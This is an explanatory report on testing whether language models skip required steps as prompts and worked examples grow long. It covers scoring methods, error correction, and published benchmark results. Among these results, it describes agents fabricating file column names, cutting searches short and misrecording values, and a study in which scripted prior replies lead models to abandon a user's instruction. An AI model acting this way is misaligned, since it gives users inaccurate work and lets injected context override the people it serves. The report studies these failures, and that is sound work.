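|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.8 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| Misses the steps in 5% of complete responses | 6.2 | 28.8 | 22.6 |
| Accepts 10% of incomplete responses | 1.6 | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| Misses the steps in 1% of complete short-prompt responses and 10% of long-prompt ones | 2.7 | 31.8 | 29.1 |

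If the detector has a miss rate of 5%, the short-prompt gap more than triples, because nearly all the short-prompt responses are complete and the detector has many chances to be wrong. The length effect barely changes, because the same error raises both gaps and mostly cancels when the insurer subtracts one from the other.

Detection errors that grow with prompt length don't cancel when you compare short and long runs. Suppose length had no effect and the model gave 441 complete and correct responses with either prompt. A detector that missed 1% of them in the short runs and 10% in the long ones would still produce an apparent length effect of 7.9 points. This could easily happen, because models may paraphrase more or abbreviate their arithmetic when the prompt is long, and a strict string search would count every such change as a skip.

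Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in a comparison of two models. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had to tell right from wrong answers to biology questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, it scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler corrected both sets of answers with error rates measured on one of them, a comparison in the case study identified the wrong model as better with high confidence. Those judges were weak and a good string search should do far better, but the insurer still has to measure its detector's errors separately for short and long prompts.

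That takes hand-labelled responses. A person reads a sample, without knowing which prompt each response came from, and decides whether the steps are there. The insurer can then correct the score with a formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

> true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

With the 5% miss rate, the detector finds all the steps in 93.1% of the correct short-prompt responses. Dividing by 0.95 recovers the true rate of 98.0%.

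The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of m and f. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good responses and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones. If that judge passes 30% of all responses, getting the 95% interval under 10 points wide takes about 200 hand-labelled responses, however many the judge has scored.

For a test of this size, checking responses by hand takes less work. The detector with the 5% miss rate flags 31 correct responses in the short runs and 144 in the long ones. Someone can read all 175 in an afternoon and remove every false alarm. They can then check a sample of the unflagged responses for skips the detector accepted. If they find none in 100, the true share of skips among the unflagged responses is probably below 3%.

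It also helps to report whether the test's own errors count for or against the model. Laban and colleagues read several hundred conversations by hand. They found that their automatic components had made a mistake in fewer than 5% of them, and that the mistake had counted against the tested model in fewer than 2%.

### False skips

Even a perfect detector can count a step as skipped when the cause has nothing to do with the instruction. The most common cause is probably the output limit, the maximum number of tokens that the developer lets the model write. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested a Qwen model on counting items in long texts. In one setting with 100,000 tokens of text, the model got 14 of 30 answers right when it reasoned first. Of the 16 failures, 12 hit the 4,096-token limit, most of them while repeating the same phrases, and only four gave a wrong total.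 The insurer should set the limit well above what a complete response needs, record why each response ended, and report the cut-off ones separately.

Refusals also need a separate count, because a detector that looks only for the clause will mark every refusal as a skip. If the model refuses more often with the long prompt, the apparent skip rate would rise but the gap would not, since a refusal never contains a correct amount.

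A step done only in hidden reasoning is harder to classify. If the prompt says "check that the policy covers the loss", the model may check this in its hidden reasoning and write nothing about it in the visible response. That isn't a skip, because the model did what the prompt asked. The prompt should have said "write one line that states whether the policy covers the loss". If the prompt does require written text and the model leaves it in the hidden reasoning, the model has skipped the step.

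Hidden reasoning also changes with prompt length. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and longer additions cut it by half. Adding turns to the conversation also shortened it. A vague instruction could therefore produce a different mix of visible and hidden steps in the short and long runs.

Differences in settings can also distort the results. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* warns that its comparison of runs with and without YaRN, a technique for extending a model's context window, can't isolate YaRN's effect because the two runs also processed requests in batches of different sizes. In the insurer's test, the model version, output limit, reasoning effort and temperature (which controls how random the choice of each token is) must be the same throughout. Alternating short and long runs is safer than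 doing all the short ones on Monday and the long ones on Friday, because the provider may update the model in between.

Running each prompt in a separate session matters just as much. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2026) gave four models 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts to see how often they answered when they should have asked for clarification or declined. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to fall into a cascade of refusals on the ambiguous prompts. Gupta then repeated the test with a new session for every prompt and three runs of each. The models still answered far too readily, but the cascade was an artifact of running the prompts one after another in the same thread.

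The same mistake would ruin a length test. If the insurer sent all its claims in one conversation, the prompt for claim 400 would include the previous 399 claims and the model's answers to them, so even the "short" prompt would be long. An early "Answer: $2,700" with no clause would also serve as an example for every later answer.

Scores close to zero are suspect for a similar reason. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that scored about zero on the question-answering part of a long-context test but normally on other parts. The developers found that the prompt's format caused the model to write more questions in the same style instead of answering. Reading ten failed responses is often enough to find this kind of problem.

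### How certain the length effect is

The 500 claims are a sample, and the standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a gap g measured on n claims, it is √(g(1 − g)/n), which gives 0.59 points for the short prompt and 1.96 points for the long one. If the two sets of responses are independent, the standard error of the length effect is √(0.59² + 1.96²) = 2.05 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.0 points, either way, so it runs from about 20 to 28 points.

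The two sets cover the same claims, so they are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired analysis for such cases. The insurer scores each result 1 if it is correct but missing a step, and 0 otherwise. For each claim, it subtracts the short-prompt score from the long-prompt score, then calculates the standard error from the spread of these 500 differences. If some claims tend to cause skips with either prompt, the subtraction removes that source of variation.

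Pairing changes little in this example because the short prompt produced only nine such responses. The interval is plus or minus 3.7 points if the model also gave such a response on all nine of those claims with the long prompt, and plus or minus 4.1 points if it did so on none of them. Pairing narrows the interval more when both prompts lead to many skips. Suppose two prompts in the grid have gaps of 30% and 40%, with 130 claims in common. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives the 10-point difference an interval of plus or minus 5.9 points, and pairing them narrows it to plus or minus 3.6.

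*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two sets of answers, so it can cover the whole grid. Seven prompts allow 21 pairwise comparisons, and if none of the differences were real, about one of the 21 would look significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, adjusts for this automatically. The insurer can also limit the problem by writing down the six comparisons it cares about before running the test.

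Models give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so it helps to run each claim several times and average the results. Miller works out the benefit for questions whose difficulty is evenly spread from very easy to very hard. Two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance, so adding new claims works better than rerunning old ones, as long as the insurer has more. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between questions.

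Repeated runs of the same claim are not independent, and neither are claims that share a policy or template, so four runs of 500 claims give fewer than 2,000 independent results. Miller calculated standard errors for real results on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that the correct value was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The remedy is to treat each group of related results as a unit when calculating the standard error.

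The insurer's grid has a version of this problem that more claims can't solve. If all 500 claims use the same filler and the same 30 worked examples, the interval reflects variation between claims but not between prompts, and one badly chosen example could produce the whole effect. Splitting the 500 claims evenly among five different sets of worked examples would show whether the result depends on the set, without adding any runs.

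*A Calibrated Instrument* also includes a null test, which compares a model with itself. The insurer can do the same by running the short prompt twice and calculating a "length effect" between the runs, which should be close to zero. With a gap of 1.8%, it should rarely exceed 1.6 points. A larger difference suggests a fault in the test, such as a setting that changed between runs.

### Rewording the instruction

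A result can also depend on the exact words of the instruction. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made nine variants of every prompt in IFEval. Three rephrased the prompt, three added a compatible instruction, and three changed a detail, such as the required number of words. A model passed a set, meaning the original prompt and its nine variants, only if it succeeded on all ten. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed 78.4% of the sets.

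Part of that drop comes from requiring the model to succeed ten times. If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed only 66% of the sets. So its failures cluster on certain prompts, and the test doesn't show that new wording makes a typical prompt much harder. But it does show that a single wording can give the wrong impression of how well a model follows a particular instruction. In a pilot experiment with a small model, Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many responses fail.

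Only rephrasing suits a length test, because an added instruction gives the model more to do and a changed detail makes it a different task. Rephrasing also affected GPT-5 the least of the three changes. The model passed 90.4% of the sets that contained the original and three rephrased versions.

The insurer could write the instruction in five ways, from "Copy the applicable clause after 'Clause:'" to "Begin by quoting the clause that applies", and use each wording in both the short and long prompts. Someone has to check that each version still requires the step. Dong and colleagues automated this check with a judging model that had access to the scoring code, and the model caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

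The insurer should then report the length effect for each wording as well as the average. If the effect is about 24 points for all five, the insurer can be fairly confident that the phrasing isn't causing the problem. If it is 60 points for one wording and 15 for the other four, the average is still 24, but the insurer could remove much of the problem by choosing a different wording.

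## What tests of leading models have found with long inputs

To answer the insurer's question directly, a test would have to give several leading models long prompts with long worked examples, require a written step, and score the same responses both strictly and leniently. Published tests that do all of this are hard to find. The closest is in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), which had models answer questions about long texts and cite the lines that support each answer, then scored the answers with and without the citations. Other tests lengthen the input but give only a strict score, or check only the format of the response. None of them lengthens the worked examples.

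### Citing one line in up to a million characters

In the main test by Banerjee and colleagues, the required step is to cite the number of every line the answer is based on. The system prompt gives this instruction, and the user's message shows the format with one short example. The text consists of book passages with numbered lines and ranges from 10,000 to 1,000,000 characters (a little over 200,000 tokens).

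This text contains one hidden sentence, for example that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years. A one-hop question asks which character cannot eat meals made with fish. A two-hop question asks which character cannot eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish. For both questions, the model should cite the sentence about Stuart. At each length, every model answered 16 questions of each type, made by placing each of four different sentences in four positions.

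These are the numbers of passing responses, out of 16, with a million characters of text:

| Model | One-hop, lenient | One-hop, strict | Two-hop, lenient | Two-hop, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 10 |

The strict and lenient scores never differed by more than one response. On one-hop questions, Gemini 3 Flash had a perfect strict score for every length, and GPT-5 had one for most lengths.

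GPT-4.1, an older model, did get worse as the text grew. It answered all 16 two-hop questions correctly with 10,000 characters of text but only 11 with a million, and it cited the right line for 10 of those 11. The still weaker o3-mini fell from 13 correct one-hop answers at 10,000 characters to 3 at 700,000, and it cited the right line for all 3. Longer text made these models worse at finding the answer, but they almost always cited the right line when they found it. An insurer would see lenient accuracy fall, with hardly any length effect.

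The length effect can't be larger than the gap with the long text, which is at most one response in 16 (about 6 points) for the three models in the table. But with only 16 responses, even an observed gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of up to about 17%, and the 16 questions are variations on just two facts.

Small differences in score between lengths are also weak evidence here that length has an effect. Gemini 3 Flash answered 11 of the 16 two-hop questions correctly with 10,000 characters of text and 15 with a million, and the extra text is unlikely to have helped. Each length used a single set of book passages, so the passages may explain some of the variation.

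### Whether asking for the citation changes the answer

Banerjee and colleagues also asked the same questions without requiring citations, which provides the control condition a length test needs. Requiring citations helped some models and hurt others. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models was 9 to 19 points higher when they had to cite lines. The required format puts the line numbers before the name, so these models may have done better because they had to find the evidence first.

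GPT-4o answered fewer questions correctly when it also had to cite. With 200,000 characters, its two-hop score fell from 14 of 16 to 7. On short texts, its one-hop score fell from 16 to 12. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B (one whose weights anyone can download) dropped from 8 correct two-hop answers to 1 with just 10,000 characters.

The strict-lenient gap doesn't show these losses, so a developer who saw only GPT-4o's scores with citations might blame the long text for them.

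### Evidence spread over several news articles

The results are very different when the model has to cite several lines. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues used 50 questions that each require two to four facts from different news articles. The model received all the articles that contained the evidence and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. Under the strict score, the model had to give the right answer and cite every line labeled as evidence. Extra citations did not count against it.

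The researchers also tried shorter inputs. A search program picked the passages most similar to the question from a collection of 609 articles, and the model saw only those passages. Each passage had 256 tokens, so the input ranged from about 1,000 tokens for 4 passages to about 51,000 for 200. The table gives lenient and strict accuracy in percent, and the gap between them in percentage points.

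| Model | 4 passages | 10 passages | 50 passages | 200 passages | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58 / 34 / **24** | 60 / 26 / **34** | 72 / 20 / **52** | 76 / 22 / **54** | 86 / 28 / **58** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 / 26 / **16** | 48 / 22 / **26** | 70 / 16 / **54** | 74 / 12 / **62** | 82 / 8 / **74** |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 / 26 / **12** | 44 / 14 / **30** | 64 / 20 / **44** | 66 / 20 / **46** | 78 / 28 / **50** |

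When the input grows from 4 passages to the whole articles, the gap widens by 34 points for GPT-5, 58 for Sonnet 4.5 and 38 for Gemini 3 Flash. At first sight, this looks like a large effect of length.

But the longer inputs also gave the models more to cite. Four passages contained an average of 36% of the facts a question needed, while 200 contained 96%. The strict score apparently required models to cite only the evidence in the input, since GPT-5 scored 34% with four passages even though they contained all the evidence for only 14% of the questions. A short input therefore often required one citation where a long one required two or more, which breaks the rule that short and long prompts must require the same steps.

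A fairer comparison is between 100 and 200 passages, because the share of facts in the input rises only from 84% to 96%. When the input doubled, the gap stayed at 54 points for GPT-5 and rose from 56 to 62 for Sonnet 4.5 and from 44 to 46 for Gemini 3 Flash. With 50 questions, each response counts for 2 points, so chance could easily explain these changes. Most of the apparent length effect probably comes from the number of citations required.

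The gap between answering correctly and passing the strict score is large, even if length did not cause it. Three open-weight models had similar gaps on 200 questions with whole articles. GLM-5.2 answered 88.5% of the questions correctly but passed the strict score on only 30%, and the figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 54% and 2%. According to Banerjee and colleagues, a model typically gave a correct answer but cited only one of the facts behind it.

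### Missing evidence and wrong evidence

A response can fail this strict score by citing nothing, only some of the evidence, or the wrong lines. A model that cites nothing or leaves out a line has skipped all or part of the required step, while one that cites the wrong line has done the step badly. An example of the latter is a claims model that copies the clause on storm damage for a burst pipe. The overall strict score doesn't separate these cases.

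Scoring citations against labels can also mark a good citation wrong. Several news articles may report the same fact, but a model gets no credit for citing one that the labels don't list. Banerjee and colleagues found a related problem in a test on scientific papers. In one version of the input, about 44% of the citations pointed to titles or abstracts. An abstract can support an answer, but the labels included only paragraphs from the body of the paper. The researchers then told the models not to cite titles and abstracts and marked the gaps between passages, and the evidence scores rose by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

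Another experiment tested more directly which evidence models miss. The researchers hid two sentences in the book passages, one about a person (for example, that she is lactose intolerant) and one about a food or drink (that a cappuccino contains steamed milk). The model had to work out who cannot drink a cappuccino and cite both sentences. The table shows how often some of the models cited each sentence.

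| Model | Cited the line about the person | Cited the line about the food or drink |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 again scored near the maximum, so having to cite two lines doesn't cause omissions in every model. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 usually left out the line about the food or drink. But they learned in training that a cappuccino contains milk, and the prompt asked only for lines the answer was based on, so a model that didn't use the line arguably didn't need to cite it. A model can't get the name without the line about the person, so failing to cite that line is a clear omission if the answer is right. Some of the missing citations probably belong to wrong answers, though.

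To test whether models left out the second sentence only because they had already learned the fact in training, the researchers replaced that sentence with a false one, such as that falafel contains minced lamb. If that were the reason, models should have cited the false sentence more often than the true one. On average, they cited it 4.6 points less often. This is evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a model that relies on its training over the text would also leave out the false sentence.

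When the text contradicted what a model knows, average lenient accuracy, which counts all correct answers, fell from 76.2% to 69.2%. Strict accuracy, which counts only correct answers with full evidence, fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. The gap between the two narrowed slightly, from 26.3 to 25.2 points, although the paper concludes that it widens. The share of correct answers with full evidence barely changed, from 65% to 64%. Results varied by model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still gave mostly correct answers but cited the evidence less reliably.

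The test on scientific papers includes the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each question was about one paper, and the models received either the full text of that paper and ten others or only three passages from those eleven papers. On questions that had an answer, both models did better with the full papers. Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 with the full papers and 0.47 with the passages, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 with the full papers and 0.50 with the passages.

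The models' citations matched the labelled evidence less well with the full papers than with the three passages. On a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous lines, Opus 4.6 scored 0.49 with the papers and 0.67 with the passages, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 and 0.56. The comparison can't show that length made the citations worse, although the results resemble what the insurer fears, which is better answers with worse evidence when the input is long. A model with three passages has far fewer lines to choose from. It also declares more questions unanswerable, sometimes correctly, in which case no citation is needed.

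### Whole novels and a simple format

The required step can be much simpler than a citation. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models entire novels and asked questions about the plot. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens. The model had to put its final answer between a pair of tags. That instruction came before the novel and the question came after it, so the model read the instruction hundreds of pages before it had to follow it.

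The table shows how often a program could not find a properly tagged answer. Each model received only the novels that fit in its context window.

| Model | Context window, tokens | Tags missing or malformed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 200,000 | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 | 26.7% |
| o4-mini | 200,000 | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200,000 | 12.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

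Input length can't explain the differences between these models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro processed the longest novels and almost always used the tags, while o1 processed only the shorter ones and omitted or garbled the tags nearly a third of the time.

Reasoning before answering made a difference for Claude Opus 4 but not for Claude Sonnet 4. With reasoning on, Opus 4 failed to tag its answer only 1.4% of the time, while Sonnet 4 still failed 26.2% of the time. Opus 4 also answered 74.3% of questions correctly with reasoning, compared with 64.9% without it. If the scoring counted untagged answers as wrong, most of that 9-point difference could come from the tags rather than a better understanding of the novel. A separate lenient score would distinguish the two.

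An answer without tags is a formatting error rather than a skipped step. Du and colleagues argue that models usually follow such simple format rules in short prompts but can get drastically worse at it in long ones. The published rates cover only the long prompts, so they don't show how much of the failure is due to length. The models all date from 2024 and 2025.

*The Instruction Gap* (2026) reports a similar fault in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which failed to format responses in HTML although the prompt explicitly required it. The number of violations differed widely between models, with 660 for GPT-5, 812 for o4-mini and 1,061 for DeepSeek R1. The paper suggests that a model's attention becomes diluted when it processes complex instructions together with a lot of other text. That is plausible, but counting violations can't test it.

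### Agents with more and more to read

An agent may start with a short prompt and fill its context window as it works. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested what happens when the request stays the same but the agent has more to read. In one task, the agent must find final exam dates on a course website and in emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. A program lengthens the task by adding courses, announcements and emails, some of them irrelevant.

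The researchers measure length by running a script that reads everything the agent would need and counting the tokens. They used 15 tasks at seven lengths, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five versions of each task at each length. That gives 75 runs per model and length. A run passes only if the files and databases are in the correct state at the end. These are the percentages of runs that passed at four of the lengths:

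| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

With 75 runs, a score of 34% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and probably more because the five versions of each task are related. The drops are far larger than this margin.

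All of these scores are strict, and there are no lenient scores to compare them with. A run can fail because the agent skipped a step, ignored the format or entered a wrong date. Zeng and colleagues read the run records and describe faults they rarely saw in short tasks.

In one case, the agent had to add its results to a file and keep the existing column names. It made up its own names without opening the file to check. The results might all have been right, so the run could have passed under lenient scoring, but a program that looks for the old column names would find nothing.

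In another case, the agent had to find every product in an online shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. The agent skipped most of the search and got the result wrong, so the run would count towards the skip rate but not the strict-lenient gap. Overall, most agents made more tool calls as the material grew to 96,000 tokens. Beyond that, the number of calls levelled off, so the agents checked a smaller and smaller share of the material.

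Other faults did not involve skipped steps. One agent read a vibration value of 1.61 for a machine and later recorded it as 2.46. These are individual cases, so they don't show how much each kind of fault lowered the scores.

Input length also doesn't explain the whole drop. A longer version of the exam task has more courses and therefore more dates to get right, so an agent that is just as careful with each entry will still fail more often.

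Models can also miss instructions that no longer fit in the context window. When a run outgrew the window, the test kept only the most recent text. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, but its runs at the 128,000 level averaged 433,000 tokens because the agent also had to read its own earlier work and repeat some searches. The test therefore dropped much of the earlier text, possibly including instructions. Losing an instruction this way is a different failure from overlooking one that is still in the prompt.

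Some further runs suggest that the amount of text in the window matters. Zeng and colleagues let the models write short programs that called the tools and returned only the final result, so the models did the same task with less intermediate output in the window. At the 128,000 level, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. However, part of the gain may come from more thorough searching, because a program goes through all the pages of a product catalogue without stopping early.

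Telling the models how much room they had left had mixed effects. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 21.3% to 33.3%, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 10.7% to 4.0%.

### Long manuals

HANDBOOK.md is closer to the insurer's situation, because it requires models to follow a manual of 20 to 124 pages. It has 65 tasks with 824 criteria in total, and a trial passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. The best configuration passed 36.2% of trials.

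This doesn't by itself show an effect of length. Each task has about 13 criteria, and a model that met each one 92.5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 36% of trials even with a one-page manual. Measuring the effect of length would require running the same tasks with only the relevant pages of each manual. A model can also fail a criterion by doing something wrong rather than by leaving something out.

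### How old the models are

Researchers have tested instruction following in long prompts since at least LIFBench (2024), but the models from that time are now only of historical interest. The newer tests don't include current models either. The most recent models in *LOCA-bench* are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only on the scientific papers.

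The delay matters because models have improved quickly at related tasks. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a roughly tenfold gain in about a year on IFScale, which tests how many instructions a model can follow at once. The high failure rates of o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 with answer tags may therefore be a poor guide to how their successors perform. The results for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 on single citations are more likely to hold, since those models were already close to the maximum score.

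| Study | Models | What was lengthened | What counted as a skip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, one line to cite | 11, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Book text, 10,000 to 1,000,000 characters | The right line missing from the citation | At most 1 response in 16 was correct without the right citation at the longest length, for the three models compared |
| Banerjee and colleagues, news articles | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | Number of passages, about 1,000 to 51,000 tokens, and whole articles | Any labelled line missing from the citation | Gap of 12 to 24 points with the shortest input and 50 to 74 with whole articles, but the longer inputs required more citations |
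| *SagaScale* | 12, including o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing within the format check; all inputs were whole novels | Answer tags missing or malformed, which is a formatting fault | 0% to 31.1% of responses, with no short-prompt rate for comparison |
| *LOCA-bench* | 7, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | Material the agent had to read, 8,000 to 256,000 tokens | No separate count; any error failed the run | Passing runs fell from 64–96% to 3–21%, with more work to do in the longer versions |
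| HANDBOOK.md | Several configurations | Nothing within a task; manuals had 20 to 124 pages | No separate count; any unmet criterion failed the trial | The best configuration passed 36.2% of trials |

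## What happens when the in-context examples are long or numerous

Each worked claim makes the prompt longer, as another page of the policy would, and also shows the model what a finished response looks like. If all 30 worked claims quote the clause, the model gets 30 examples of following the insurer's instruction, but if none of them does, it gets 30 examples of ignoring it. Adding examples could therefore make the model skip the step more or less often, depending on whether the examples include it.

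### Complete, incomplete and contradictory examples

A complete example contains every required step. An incomplete example omits a step, such as a worked claim that gives only "Answer: $2,700". A contradictory example replaces a step with something else, such as summarising the clause when the instruction is to copy it word for word.

| Examples | Likely effect of the added length | Likely effect of the pattern | Skip rate as examples are added |
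|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | More skips | Fewer skips | Could rise or fall |
| Incomplete | More skips | More skips | Rises |
| Contradictory | More skips | More skips | Rises, probably fastest |

Contradictory examples should influence the model most because it can't follow both the examples and the instruction. When the examples are incomplete, the model can give the amount in the same form as the examples and still add the clause.

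The insurer can separate the effect of the examples' pattern from the effect of prompt length by testing four prompts. Each contains 3 or 30 worked claims, either all complete or all missing the calculation. A few extra words in the incomplete claims keep the lengths equal. Suppose the model skips the calculation in 4% of responses with 3 complete claims and 7% with 30, but in 15% with 3 incomplete claims and 60% with 30. The length grows by the same amount, so length alone can't explain why the skip rate rises by 3 points with complete claims and 45 with incomplete ones. The 3-point rise may also understate the effect of length, because the complete examples may have prevented some skips.

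### One instruction against up to 50 scripted replies

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on examples that contradict an instruction. The user tells the model to give the same answer to every question, such as "USA", and then asks trivia questions. The researchers scripted the model's first 1 to 50 replies, all of which answer "EU" instead, and the model then answers a new question on its own. They tested 13 models with 12 different numbers of scripted replies and 35 sets of questions for each number.

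Five instructions required a fixed output like "USA" or "The earth is round". Eight others set a task, such as translating each question into Russian, while the scripted replies did something else, such as translating it into French. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all numbers of scripted replies, and the smallest number of scripted replies at which they followed it 50% of the time or less.

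| Model | Fixed output, average | Replies to reach 50% | Task, average | Replies to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |

The average over all 13 models was 27% for fixed outputs and 43% for tasks. The models followed instructions less often as the scripted replies accumulated. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, followed the task instructions every time after one scripted reply, less than half the time after 16, and almost never after 50.

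A model's general ability did not predict its resistance well. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the older models, was by far the best at fixed outputs, and Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for this. Training seems to matter. An early version of OLMo 3.1 32B, trained only to imitate sample conversations, followed the task instructions 4% of the time on average. After further training on which of two responses people prefer, it followed them 22% of the time.

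For some models, compliance depended heavily on the content of the instruction. Opus 4.6 followed fixed-output instructions 87% of the time when the required output was something true or positive about being helpful, and 6% of the time when it was the opposite. Its 49% average is therefore a poor guide to how often it would follow a neutral instruction, such as copying a clause.

### Varied replies have a weaker pull

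Unlike an instruction to give a fixed output, a task instruction requires the model to engage with the question and produces replies that vary between questions. To find out which difference protects the instruction, Camassa and Shiller ran two further tests on three models. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which requires reading it but produces a one-word reply. In the other, it had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal or a geography topic.

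GPT-5.2 followed the classification instruction 17% of the time and the two random-fact instructions 79% and 94% of the time. Gemma-3 27B showed a similar but smaller difference. Varied wording therefore seems to help more than engaging with the question. However, Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, at 93% for classification and 51% and 73% for the random facts.

If the same holds for worked claims, examples that give only the amount are the riskiest to show the model, because 30 lines of "Answer:" followed by a figure look much like 30 repetitions of "EU". Thirty customer letters without the required notice would at least differ from one another.

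### Reasoning and a warning about the examples

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning before the answer, and both did better with it. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% on fixed outputs and from 57% to 92% on tasks. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on tasks. The paper's main results list a different figure for GPT-5.2 on fixed outputs without reasoning, 10% instead of 17%.

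Some of the remaining failures are visible in Hermes's reasoning text. In one case, the model noted that the earlier replies were mistakes, resolved to answer "USA" from then on, and then wrote "EU". In another, it reasoned that the user had probably meant French all along because the earlier replies were in French, so it translated the question into French. That inference has some basis, because a developer who writes one instruction and 30 examples that break it has given the model conflicting evidence about what the developer wants.

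Camassa and Shiller also warned the models that the scripted replies were not their own and would stop at some point. Five of six models then followed the "USA"-type instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B improved the most, from 14% to 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only from 37% to 46%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. They attribute this drop to noise from the small sample, but they ran 15 trials for each number of scripted replies, so a 48-point drop is hard to explain by chance. The average gain over the six models was 8 points, with a 95% interval from −25 to 41, so the warning is not a dependable fix.

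Asking the model to predict which behaviour it would show also had mixed results. The question can remind the model of the instructed behaviour, but it also mentions the scripted behaviour. After making a prediction, GPT-5.2 followed fixed-output instructions more often (33% instead of 10%), while Sonnet 4.6 followed them less often (14% instead of 41%).

### What this implies for examples that obey the instruction

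The pattern in the replies must be responsible for most of these failures, because length can't explain them. Fifty short trivia questions with one-word replies come to perhaps 1,000 tokens, less than the insurer's shortest prompt. Four of the 13 models dropped to 50% or less on fixed outputs after a single scripted reply, when the instruction was one exchange away.

It is plausible that complete examples influence the model as strongly as incomplete ones, so that 30 worked claims with the clause would make the model copy it nearly every time. Camassa and Shiller didn't test this, because every scripted reply in their study broke the instruction. Their results also can't show whether a long series of complete examples eventually does harm. A follow-up study would need to run the same conversations with scripted replies that say "USA", and add filler text to some of them.

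The scripted replies also appeared as the model's own earlier turns, which may influence it more than worked claims labelled as examples inside a single message. The rates in the table shouldn't be read as skip rates, because a model that writes "EU" has replaced the required output rather than left out a clause.

### Hundreds of complete examples

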